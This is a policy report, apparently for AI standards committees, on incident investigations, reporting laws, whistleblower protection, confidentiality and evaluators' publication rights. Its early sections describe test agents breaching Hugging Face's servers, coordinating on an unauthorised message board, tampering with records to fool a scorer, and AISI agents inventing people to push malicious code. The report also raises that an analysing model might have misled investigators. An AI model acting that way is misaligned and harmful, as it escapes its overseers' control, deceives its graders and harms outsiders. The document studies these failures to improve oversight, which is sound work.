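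Three people could not read more than 1,000 very long transcripts in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model had powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR caught several errors in the analysis and could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled it. The analysis used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

#### How OpenAI's edits affected the report

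METR was free to describe the general scope and terms of its work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, and it sent comments or redactions in four rounds between 2 and 24 August. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model.

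According to a statement on the first page, the report notes every OpenAI redaction that was important to METR's conclusions. Readers can therefore see where most of the important gaps are, but not the changes METR made to emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators influenced its judgement during editing, though it stands by its conclusions.

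METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, thought OpenAI was taking credit for an independent investigation after imposing extremely restrictive terms. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents and publishes its own findings. The three visits partly support both views. OpenAI supplied much better material when METR pointed out gaps, but METR could return only because OpenAI invited it.

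### What became known about testing practice

The most useful facts for a standards drafter come from OpenAI's own technical report and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The dates in the table also come from these two reports. METR did not see the technical report before publication, and checking its claims was outside METR's scope.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw or did | Question for a drafter |
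|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Whom must the team tell? |
| 27 June | Staff traced a security alert to a hacking test; the on-call responders advised that stopping it was not required | Who can stop a test, and on what grounds? |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to an internal system, and took it offline | What must staff understand before they restart? |
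| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed | Who approves the restart? |
| 19 July | An alert led to the discovery, eight days after agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers | How soon should monitoring catch this? |

The leaders handling the response on 5 July did not know how significant the agents' message board was, although another team had seen signs of it in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the report as showing that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some signals could have triggered an earlier response. A clause that only required developers to monitor their tests would not have solved this problem, because the monitoring worked on 27 June but staff let the test continue.

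According to the reports, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks before the incident. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. OpenAI thinks a main cause of the agents' behaviour was that they refused to give up on tasks that seemed impossible. A standard could require testers to check that each task has a solution, or to give the model an acceptable way to stop.

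OpenAI had mostly used its automated monitors, which read a model's reasoning, on internal coding work, and less on research and testing. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this. Under its new rules, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A committee could ask other developers how long they allow staff to check such an alert.

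### A public body reports on itself

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar failure the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed on 28 July that unusual data was leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the test runs within about an hour. Cyber Daily dates the public report to 4 August, a week later.

AISI gave seven models a hacking challenge across 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

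The institute admits it had deliberately allowed internet access and had not reconsidered that decision quickly enough as models improved. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete without going out of bounds. General security monitoring caught the problem; the institute had none designed to watch the test as it ran.

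AISI gives the total number of runs, which makes its figures easier to interpret than a list of failures alone. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). These rates are a poor basis for comparing the models because the runs did not fail independently. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused what it had left behind.

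AISI's account covers the subjects that OpenAI kept out of METR's investigation, including which safeguards were missing and what will change. It is still a self-assessment, in which the institute says its own safety practices are strong. AISI planned a review by METR but had not yet agreed the scope. Because both organisations lacked adequate monitoring of tests in progress, a committee has reason to ask every developer and evaluator about such monitoring.

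### What the law requires developers to report

California, New York and the EU set different deadlines for incident reports, and the public sees little of what developers file.

| | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an authority such as the police | An annual report from 2027, anonymised and aggregated |
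| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same as California | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | An annual report by that office |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death or serious harm to health; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment; under the code, also serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No regular public summary required |

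Under the EU code, signatories have two days to file a first report on serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

The Hugging Face intrusion does not clearly meet California's definition. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below the statute's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The provision on deception applies only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. METR found that when agents gave a reason to tamper with their records, the reason was to fool the automated scorer.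 Lawyers could argue over whether that counts. The intrusion fits the EU code's category for cybersecurity breaches better.

The alert of 27 June probably would not have triggered any of these duties on its own, because nobody outside OpenAI was yet known to have been harmed. But the decision to let the test run is one of the most informative facts in the case, and a standards body that waits for the states' annual summaries is unlikely to learn about such decisions.

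### What staff can say, and to whom

Before these laws, staff had little protection when they warned about dangers that did not involve breaking the law. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbade criticism and to support open criticism. They also asked companies to set up anonymous channels to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against staff who went public after other channels had failed.

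California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection covers reports of a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or of a violation of the Act, made to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass reports to directors and officers every quarter. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual anonymised summary of reports from staff.

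In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The AI Office opened an online tool in November 2025 that lets people report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. It is less clear how much the directive protects someone who works for a developer in San Francisco.

Standards committees and outside evaluators are not on SB 53's list of recipients for protected disclosures. An engineer who tells a committee that staff skipped a test therefore can't rely on the section that would protect the same statement to the Attorney General. The committee should explain this before the engineer says anything sensitive.

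### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute in October 2026 showed that contact with outside evaluators can be risky even for staff whose job includes it. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), the company said on 1 October that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

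The researchers responded publicly a week later. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

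Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that he denied this. Wang wrote that the dismissals signalled to remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

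The three also sent a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. According to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), they asked the company to keep its promise to admit outside monitors and to preserve the ability to monitor its models.

OpenAI answered on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising them. It agreed with the researchers about preserving the ability to monitor models, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

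Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter, such as the rule the company says they broke, the messages in question, or written instructions on what Korbak could tell METR. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break an information policy while doing the job the company gave them. A committee can cite the case as evidence that staff who deal with evaluators need written permission specifying what they may share, with whom and through which channel, but it shouldn't cite the case as proof of retaliation or of a leak. It can then ask each developer for a blank copy of that permission.

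Other staff speak publicly after leaving. Geo News reported that David Robinson, a senior member of OpenAI's safety systems team, resigned in September and criticised the company's "unimpeded optimism" in *The Atlantic*. An interviewer could ask him for an example of a decision that this optimism affected, because a general judgement about a company's culture is hard to turn into a requirement.

### Collecting near misses

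After the Hugging Face intrusion, METR proposed that companies systematically log cases of agents misbehaving and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). A standard could start by requiring the log, since staff can't reliably report near misses from memory.

Developers could then send a standards body a short form for each near miss. The form would record what kind of work was under way, which control failed or held, who noticed, how long it took anyone to act, who decided to continue or stop, and what the company changed. To learn whether a decision like the one on 27 June was unusual, the body should also ask for totals, such as how many alerts about running tests reached on-call staff in the past six months and how many of those tests the staff stopped.

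To protect people who report near misses in American aviation, NASA removes names from the reports it collects, and the aviation regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. A standards body can remove names, but it can't waive penalties or stop an employer from dismissing someone. It should therefore record a name only if it needs one, and refuse confidential files it can't store securely. If someone describes a serious danger or a breach of the law, it should direct them to the Attorney General, the AI Office or a lawyer. A company that sends a near-miss form must still file any report the law requires.

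There are so few frontier developers that removing names is not enough to hide which one an incident report came from. The body can publish the general pattern without describing the event, for example "staff who saw an early warning did not know whom to tell", and wait to do so until at least three developers have reported something similar. If the same weakness could soon cause harm at another company, the body should ask the affected developer to warn the others at once, through the Forum or a government institute, and publish the pattern later.

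## Confidentiality and the right to publish

Before a developer shows a committee its release records, its lawyers will want to know who can read them, whether a court or a journalist could obtain them, and what the committee may publish. The committee needs to be able to answer these questions. It also needs to know why the material is secret, because it should handle a trade secret differently from a customer's name.

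### Six reasons for secrecy

| Reason | Example | What the committee can ask for instead |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | Why a change in training made a model better at coding | Access for named readers; a description of the practice without the recipe |
| Security detail | Which activities a monitoring system does not cover | Confirmation from a competent third party; the detail itself once the developer has closed the gap |
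| Knowledge that would help misuse | A prompt that gets past a biology filter | The test result, with the prompt seen only by a qualified institute |
| Personal and customer data | The name of the engineer who handled an alert | The same record with roles in place of names |
| Legal privilege | A lawyer's advice on whether the company had to report an incident | The dates and facts of the incident |
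| Embarrassment | A manager refused the safety team's request for a delay | The record itself, because embarrassment is not a valid ground |

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer. A company that shows its lawyer's advice to outsiders may lose that protection in a later lawsuit, so it has a good reason to refuse to share it. But the committee rarely needs the advice, and facts don't become privileged just because someone told them to a lawyer.

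The reasons for confidentiality also expire at different times. A release date needs to stay secret only until the release, and a security gap only until someone fixes it, but instructions for making a weapon may stay dangerous for decades. A developer that wants everything kept secret forever has probably not considered which reason applies.

No company will say that it is withholding a fact because the fact is embarrassing, so the committee has to work out when that is the real reason. It can check whether the company has published the same kind of fact when it was flattering. A developer that once announced that its evaluators had five weeks can hardly call the time allowed a trade secret when the next team gets four days. The committee can also compare a refusal with what has been published about other developers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) gives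 the coverage of Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, as 10 per cent. Another developer that refuses on security grounds to state its own coverage should explain why its case is different.

Some facts are both valuable to competitors and important for judging risk. A person with knowledge of the companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. One such fact is how much a developer's AI speeds up its research, which would interest every rival and also bears on how soon the company might lose control of the work.

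Evaluators also have secrets, especially their unpublished test questions. *Position* (2025), a paper on the external evaluation of proprietary AI, describes a "mutual privacy problem" when each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. A confidentiality agreement that protects only the developer therefore solves only part of this problem.

### What the law protects

EU and American law define a trade secret in similar terms. The information must not be generally known, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer that emails a document to an open committee without a confidentiality agreement may therefore weaken its claim to any secret in it, so its lawyers may have good reason to insist on an agreement. Trade secret law does not stop anyone from discovering the same thing independently,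 so a committee that learns of a practice from a second, lawful source can use it. The committee should record which source supplied what so that it can prove this later.

Trade secret law has exceptions for people who expose wrongdoing. The EU's trade secrets directive protects someone who reveals misconduct in the public interest. American federal law protects a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Neither exception would help an engineer who describes a lawful testing procedure to a standards committee.

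#### Evidence held by public bodies

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. This duty covers trade secrets and source code, and also protects investigations, audits and national security. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work, must secure it, and must delete it when they no longer need it. A standards committee that hopes to consult the data years later could therefore find that it has been deleted.

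Anyone in the EU can ask the Commission for documents under its access rules. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest. If a committee asked for the developers' replies to the August information requests while the Commission is still investigating, the Commission would probably object on both grounds. A request for the blank questionnaire would be more likely to succeed because the questionnaire contains no company's secrets, although the Commission could still argue that it reveals the direction of the inquiry.

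In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act gives the public a right to federal agencies' records, with nine exemptions. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from someone outside it. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private in practice and the government has promised to do the same. Other exemptions protect classified material and personal privacy. The agency must still release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the protected material. It normally notifies the company before releasing information so that the company can object. A separate statute makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority.

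Whether a developer gets this protection depends on how it hands over the information. NIST does not protect comments on its drafts or letters of interest in its consortium. But once a company has signed a cooperative research agreement, the statute on such agreements bars NIST from disclosing trade secrets the company contributes to the joint work. An engineer who wants to explain a failed safeguard to NIST should therefore wait until the company has signed.

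#### Evidence held by a private committee

A private standards committee has none of these statutory protections and can rely only on contracts and general trade secret law. Freedom-of-information law doesn't normally apply to it, so journalists have no right to its files. But no statute requires its members to keep a developer's secrets, they face no criminal penalty for careless disclosure, and a court can order the committee to hand over documents in a lawsuit. A contract binds only the people who sign it, and a document sent to a committee's mailing list may reach national groups whose members have not signed it.

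A committee writing a standard at the Commission's request would be rash to promise a developer that Article 78 binds its members to confidentiality. The article extends to "any other natural or legal person" involved in applying the Act, and the committee might argue that this includes its members, but drafting a standard is rather different from applying the law. Even if the article did cover them, a duty of secrecy would not by itself protect the file from a court order. If a government official sits on a private committee, such as a NIST employee, a copy of the file that the official takes back to the office may also become an agency record. The public could then request it, and the agency could withhold it only under an exemption.

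Formal standards bodies are also meant to be open. American national standards, for example, must come from a process in which anyone materially affected can take part. This openness helps when members debate a text, but it makes evidence hard to keep confidential. The committee can keep sensitive evidence from all its members by having one or two people under contract read it and give the members a statement they can debate, such as "one developer stopped a running test within 30 minutes of an alert".

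### Rivals in the same room

Competition law would limit what developers tell one another even if they had no secrets to protect. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibit agreements that restrict competition. Exchanging sensitive information with a rival can itself break these laws, because companies that know one another's plans can stop competing without agreeing to.

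Competition law allows some cooperation on standards. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, it is generally acceptable if participation is open, the procedure is transparent, adoption is voluntary, and everyone can use the standard on fair terms. In the United States, a 2004 law reduces the damages a standards organisation could face in an antitrust case. The law does not give participating companies the same protection, and it does not cover exchanges of information, such as costs and prices, that the standard doesn't require.

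Engineers from rival developers can usually discuss how to run a biology test or why a type of monitor raises false alarms. They should not tell each other the next model's release date, its price or how much computing power they have reserved for it. Questions about the burden of a requirement are awkward because a useful answer would reveal a developer's costs. The wording of the requirement also matters. An understanding among developers that nobody will give more than 20 days for outside testing would be much harder to defend than a standard that sets 20 days as a minimum and leaves each company free to give more.

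Developers can reduce the antitrust risk by sending their figures to an independent collector that publishes only totals or averages. In guidance written for health care, American antitrust agencies said they would not normally challenge a survey if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five organisations contributed to each figure, and none accounted for more than 25 per cent of it. The agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023, so meeting these conditions no longer guarantees that a survey is safe from challenge, but they are still a sensible check on its design.

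#### Why an average of four can reveal one

Data from only four frontier developers would fail the five-contributor condition. A numerical example shows why the condition exists. Suppose four companies each report how many working days their evaluators had before the last release.

| Company | Days |
|---|---|
| A | 22 |
| B | 18 |
| C | 10 |
| D | 6 |
| Average | 14 |

Publishing only an average can still reveal one developer's figure. Suppose a collector asks four developers, A, B, C and D, how many days they gave their evaluators, and publishes only the average of 14. A's and B's evaluators have already reported publicly that they had 22 and 18 days, and C knows that it gave 10. C can subtract these three figures from the total of 56 and learn that D gave six days.

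Outsiders can work out one company's figure from two averages, without knowing any individual figures. Suppose D drops out the next year and the other three repeat their answers, so the average rises from 14 to 16.7. The total falls from 56 to 50, which means D's figure was six days. Rounding gives only modest protection. If the collector had published 14 and 17, D's figure could be anywhere between 1.5 and 8.5 days, which is still far below 20. A count can reveal more than an average, since "none of the four" discloses every company's answer.

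The collector could instead publish a statement designed for the committee's decision, such as "at least one company gave 20 days and at least one did not". The committee would learn that the requirement is feasible but not yet universal, and the statement gives no total from which a company could subtract its own answer. Before publishing, the collector should work out what each company could deduce by combining the statement with its own answer and everything already public. It should also tell contributors in advance that it may publish nothing if this check shows that someone could be identified.

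### Reading without taking copies

Four arrangements let a committee learn what it needs while keeping fewer copies of a developer's documents, which limits what it could leak. They are ordered from the easiest for a developer to accept to the most demanding.

1. **Showing a record on screen.** An employee shares it in a call with everything but the relevant details covered, and the reader writes those down.
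2. **Named readers.** The developer sends a document to two or three people who have signed an agreement, and who may tell the committee only what the agreement allows. They should have no current work for a competitor.
3. **A reading room.** The readers go to a supervised room, or use a locked-down computer, where they can search the documents but not copy them.
4. **On-site inspection.** The readers see the live system, choose entries themselves and ask staff what they mean. Only this arrangement gives them a good chance of noticing that a document is missing.

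Reading rooms raise the same problem as the Illinois law's limits on note-taking. The developer should keep a sealed set of exactly what the first reader saw, so that a second reader can check the conclusions, and should let the first reader take away an index of it. The developer should also agree not to read the first reader's notes except to look for specified secrets, because the notes reveal what the reader suspects.

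A small standards body could borrow METR's published rules for handling secrets. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (17 February 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within the organisation. The level appears as a prefix on documents and chat channels, so staff don't have to remember it. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows the developer. Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can generate or see its answers.

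METR's policy includes a list of easy mistakes, which is the part an outsider would be least likely to think of. A meeting title shown on the screen outside a conference room can reveal a secret. An employee who bets on a public prediction market may reveal what they know. Saying that METR does not have access to a particular model also reveals information, because a later refusal to answer will look like a yes. New staff practise on mock questions in one-to-one training. METR logs and reviews slips and near misses, much as a standards body might ask developers to do.

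METR also restricts logins to approved devices, controls which programs can run, monitors its systems for intrusions and has an outside test or audit at least once a year. Even so, it had two notable security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive in either case. Attackers target even an organisation with these controls, so a committee run by volunteers with ordinary email accounts should not accept files on unreleased models.

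### Who decides what evaluators may publish

Secure handling determines who can read the evidence. Open dispute began in autumn 2026 over whether an evaluator may then publish its findings.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence". More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated 18 September. It asks for access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees and for candid one-to-one conversations with staff. Companies could redact reports only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. The letter also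 calls for narrower non-disclosure agreements, direct contact with company boards, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unfavourable report.

However, Reuters reported in mid-October that as late as 5 October both companies were privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, citing two people familiar with the negotiations. The companies feared that evaluators working inside them would carry secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company staff observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

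Anthropic and OpenAI both disputed parts of this description. Anthropic said it did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over whole reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

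These replies are consistent with much of what the sources said. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over the full text, but a company that alone decides what is confidential can still remove the sentences that matter. The sources were anonymous and may have been trying to improve their side's bargaining position. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had already moved on by 8 October.

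The proposed safeguards against leaks also have drawbacks. An employee who knows that a colleague is observing the interview will say less. A rule against working at two labs at once would protect secrets, but it would use up scarce experts faster and leave fewer people who can compare companies. Applying it to individuals for a few months would do less damage than applying it to a whole organisation. Even without such rules, evaluators know they give something up for privileged access, whether or not anyone says so, as Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters.

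#### Anthropic's three tiers

On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters reported that Anthropic was developing three tiers of access.

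| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A narrowly defined investigation | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio, reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report |
| Second | More information | No approval; limited redactions that the evaluator may publicly challenge | None named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

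Anthropic said it can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted text. Within weeks, METR had a possible first serious use for that right, because its November review of automated research at Anthropic appeared with some key findings redacted, as the blogger thezvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

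Reports of the agreement differ on whether it limits what METR's staff can see or what METR can publish. Reuters' longer article describes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits to METR's staff. CNA, carrying a shorter Reuters item, lists customer data, privileged information and certain architecture details as things Anthropic may redact from METR's reports. Both may be true, but the difference matters because an evaluator can say whether removing a passage is important only if they have read it. A contract should therefore list separately what the evaluator may not see and what readers may not see.

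The first tier gives Anthropic a veto over publication. This is understandable, since a new evaluator may misunderstand an unfamiliar system, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the current review. But readers can't tell how many first-tier reviews a company declined to approve. A public register of every review that begins would largely fix this.

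Jacob Krell, a director at the security firm Suzu Labs, criticized the size of METR's team. In comments that Global Security Mag published on 16 October, he wrote that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, and Krell pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners who rotate and follow decades of established process. He argued that six people with an employee's access also receive an employee's volume of documents, and would spend most of their time keeping up.

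Krell didn't estimate how many people would be enough, and two other commenters in the same article welcomed the arrangement without objecting to its size. His argument about volume is still persuasive, because the three people who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion already had more to read than they could manage without AI. METR's tightest constraint is probably the supply of trained people whom both sides trust, not money, since it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Rather than set a headcount, a standard could require evaluators to state which subjects they examined, which they sampled and which they never reached, so that readers don't mistake six people's work for a complete audit.

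#### OpenAI's terms in November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of these organisations have disclosed enough for outsiders to compare the terms.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review on OpenAI's premises, starting in early December, of how well the company's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff, supplies the devices and covers computing costs, but does not pay Transluce. Transluce controls its report, though OpenAI sees it in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will report which access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. Disputes can be escalated to a safety committee of the OpenAI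 Foundation's board, which also receives the unredacted findings.

Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish any results about such models. Unlike a redaction, this ban applies to every result, harmless or not, and it covers internal deployment, which standards bodies know least about.

Apollo Research has a team of six working on a four-month pilot of embedded evaluations at OpenAI. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the pilot. Thezvi's post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes Apollo at length, gives further terms. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns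 in conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

Attestation is useful because an employee may be mistaken or speak loosely, but it also gives the company influence over evidence that documents don't contain. Apollo's right to report a refusal reduces this problem, although readers would learn only that OpenAI would not confirm some claim.

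Critics said the pilot fell short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, noting that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI could dictate different terms to each assessor.

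OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. The last point is correct, and standards writers have an opportunity to fill that gap.

### Turning criteria for redactions into contract terms

METR's March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report is a starting point for such a standard, because METR had read the full text and could judge each of the five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. The first column below summarises the four questions METR asked about those passages. For each question, the last column gives a term that a standard could require in every contract between a developer and an external evaluator.

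| METR's criterion | What METR found | Contract term |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: what kind of material is missing, and how much? | Five redactions, each marked with a footnote | The developer marks every redaction where it occurs, and the evaluator may publish its length and general subject |
| Justification: is the stated reason right? | Four cited intellectual property and one public safety; METR would have added operational security to the last | Each redaction cites a reason from a closed list, which excludes embarrassment; the evaluator may publicly disagree |
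| Balance: does the company's interest outweigh the public's? | Disclosure would have cost Anthropic something and told the public little, but part of one passage could have been published | The developer removes as little as possible, offers a paraphrase or range, and sets a date for reconsidering |
| Materiality: does the missing text affect a disagreement? | The redacted text had no large influence on METR's conclusions | The evaluator alone decides whether a redaction removed important evidence, and says which conclusion it affects |

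An evaluator can briefly describe what was redacted without revealing it. When a reader asked what was missing from METR's report on GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He added that none of these omissions had affected the conclusions.

These four terms leave some gaps. They apply to text that someone wrote and then removed, while Anthropic had also told METR things in private correspondence that never entered its report. METR did not assess whether each of those should have been public. The criteria also concern the developer's report and not the evaluator's own. In March Anthropic could still veto METR's entire review, although it only had METR reword one minor point. METR was free throughout to say that a review was under way, so a veto would at least have been noticed.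 A standard could close these gaps with a few more terms:

- **Notice at the start.** The evaluator may announce the review and its scope before work begins, so that a company can't withdraw silently, as METR's spring pilot allowed.
- **No veto, and a deadline.** The developer has ten working days to propose redactions. After that, the evaluator may publish.
- **A list of private evidence.** The evaluator may name the subjects on which unpublished information influenced its conclusions.
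- **No bans by category.** The developer justifies each redaction separately, even when it concerns an internal model.
- **An appeal.** Someone outside the team under review decides disputes within a fixed time, and receives the unredacted report.
- **A reader for the standards body.** One named person may read the removed passages about practice, under the same security rules as the evaluator.
- **No retaliation.** The developer may not end access, withhold agreed funding or sue because a conclusion is unfavourable.

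The ten days are a guess, which a committee should test against evaluators' experience. OpenAI took about three weeks over the Hugging Face investigation, but that report quoted a lot of raw material.

Developers may respond to strong publication rights by showing evaluators less. This is a serious objection, because the right to publish is of little use to an evaluator who sees nothing of interest. A standard can let evaluators accept limits on publication in exchange for wider access, provided that they may always disclose the terms of the agreement, any requests the developer refused, and whether redactions affected their conclusions. If a developer rejects these disclosures, readers have to trust the report without knowing who controlled it.

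## Judging how far the evidence can be trusted

A committee that has collected system cards, interview notes and a few redacted reviews has evidence of very uneven quality. Labels such as "known" and "claimed" are enough for planning the next request, but to defend a requirement in public, the committee also has to say how strong its evidence is, in a way others can check.

### Grading each claim

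It is better to grade claims than documents, because a system card may contain one figure that an outside evaluator confirmed and another that nobody could check. For each claim, the grader answers five questions:

1. Who produced the evidence, and what would they gain or lose from a different answer?
2. Who could have checked it, and did they?
3. What did the developer withhold, and could it change the answer?
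4. How old is the evidence, and which model or version of a policy does it describe?
5. Does an independent source agree?

The grade depends only on who produced the evidence and who checked it. The table uses an invented claim as its example, that a developer stops tests when its monitors raise a serious alert.

| Grade | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unverified statement | The developer says so, without a detail that an outsider could check | "Our staff take every alert seriously" |
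| 2. Checkable statement | The developer gives a date, number or name that someone could contradict, but nobody has checked it | "Staff stopped 4 of 31 tests in six months" |
| 3. Supplied record | An outsider has read the original records or data, but the developer chose or prepared them | An evaluator reads the log entries for the four stopped tests |
| 4. Independently inspected record | An outsider chose the records or ran the test, and could have found a counterexample | An evaluator draws ten alerts at random from the full log and traces each to a decision |

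The grader records omissions, age and agreement as notes beside the grade. If the grader combined everything into one score, a two-year-old inspection and a recent but unsupported claim might receive the same score, although the committee would need to respond to them quite differently.

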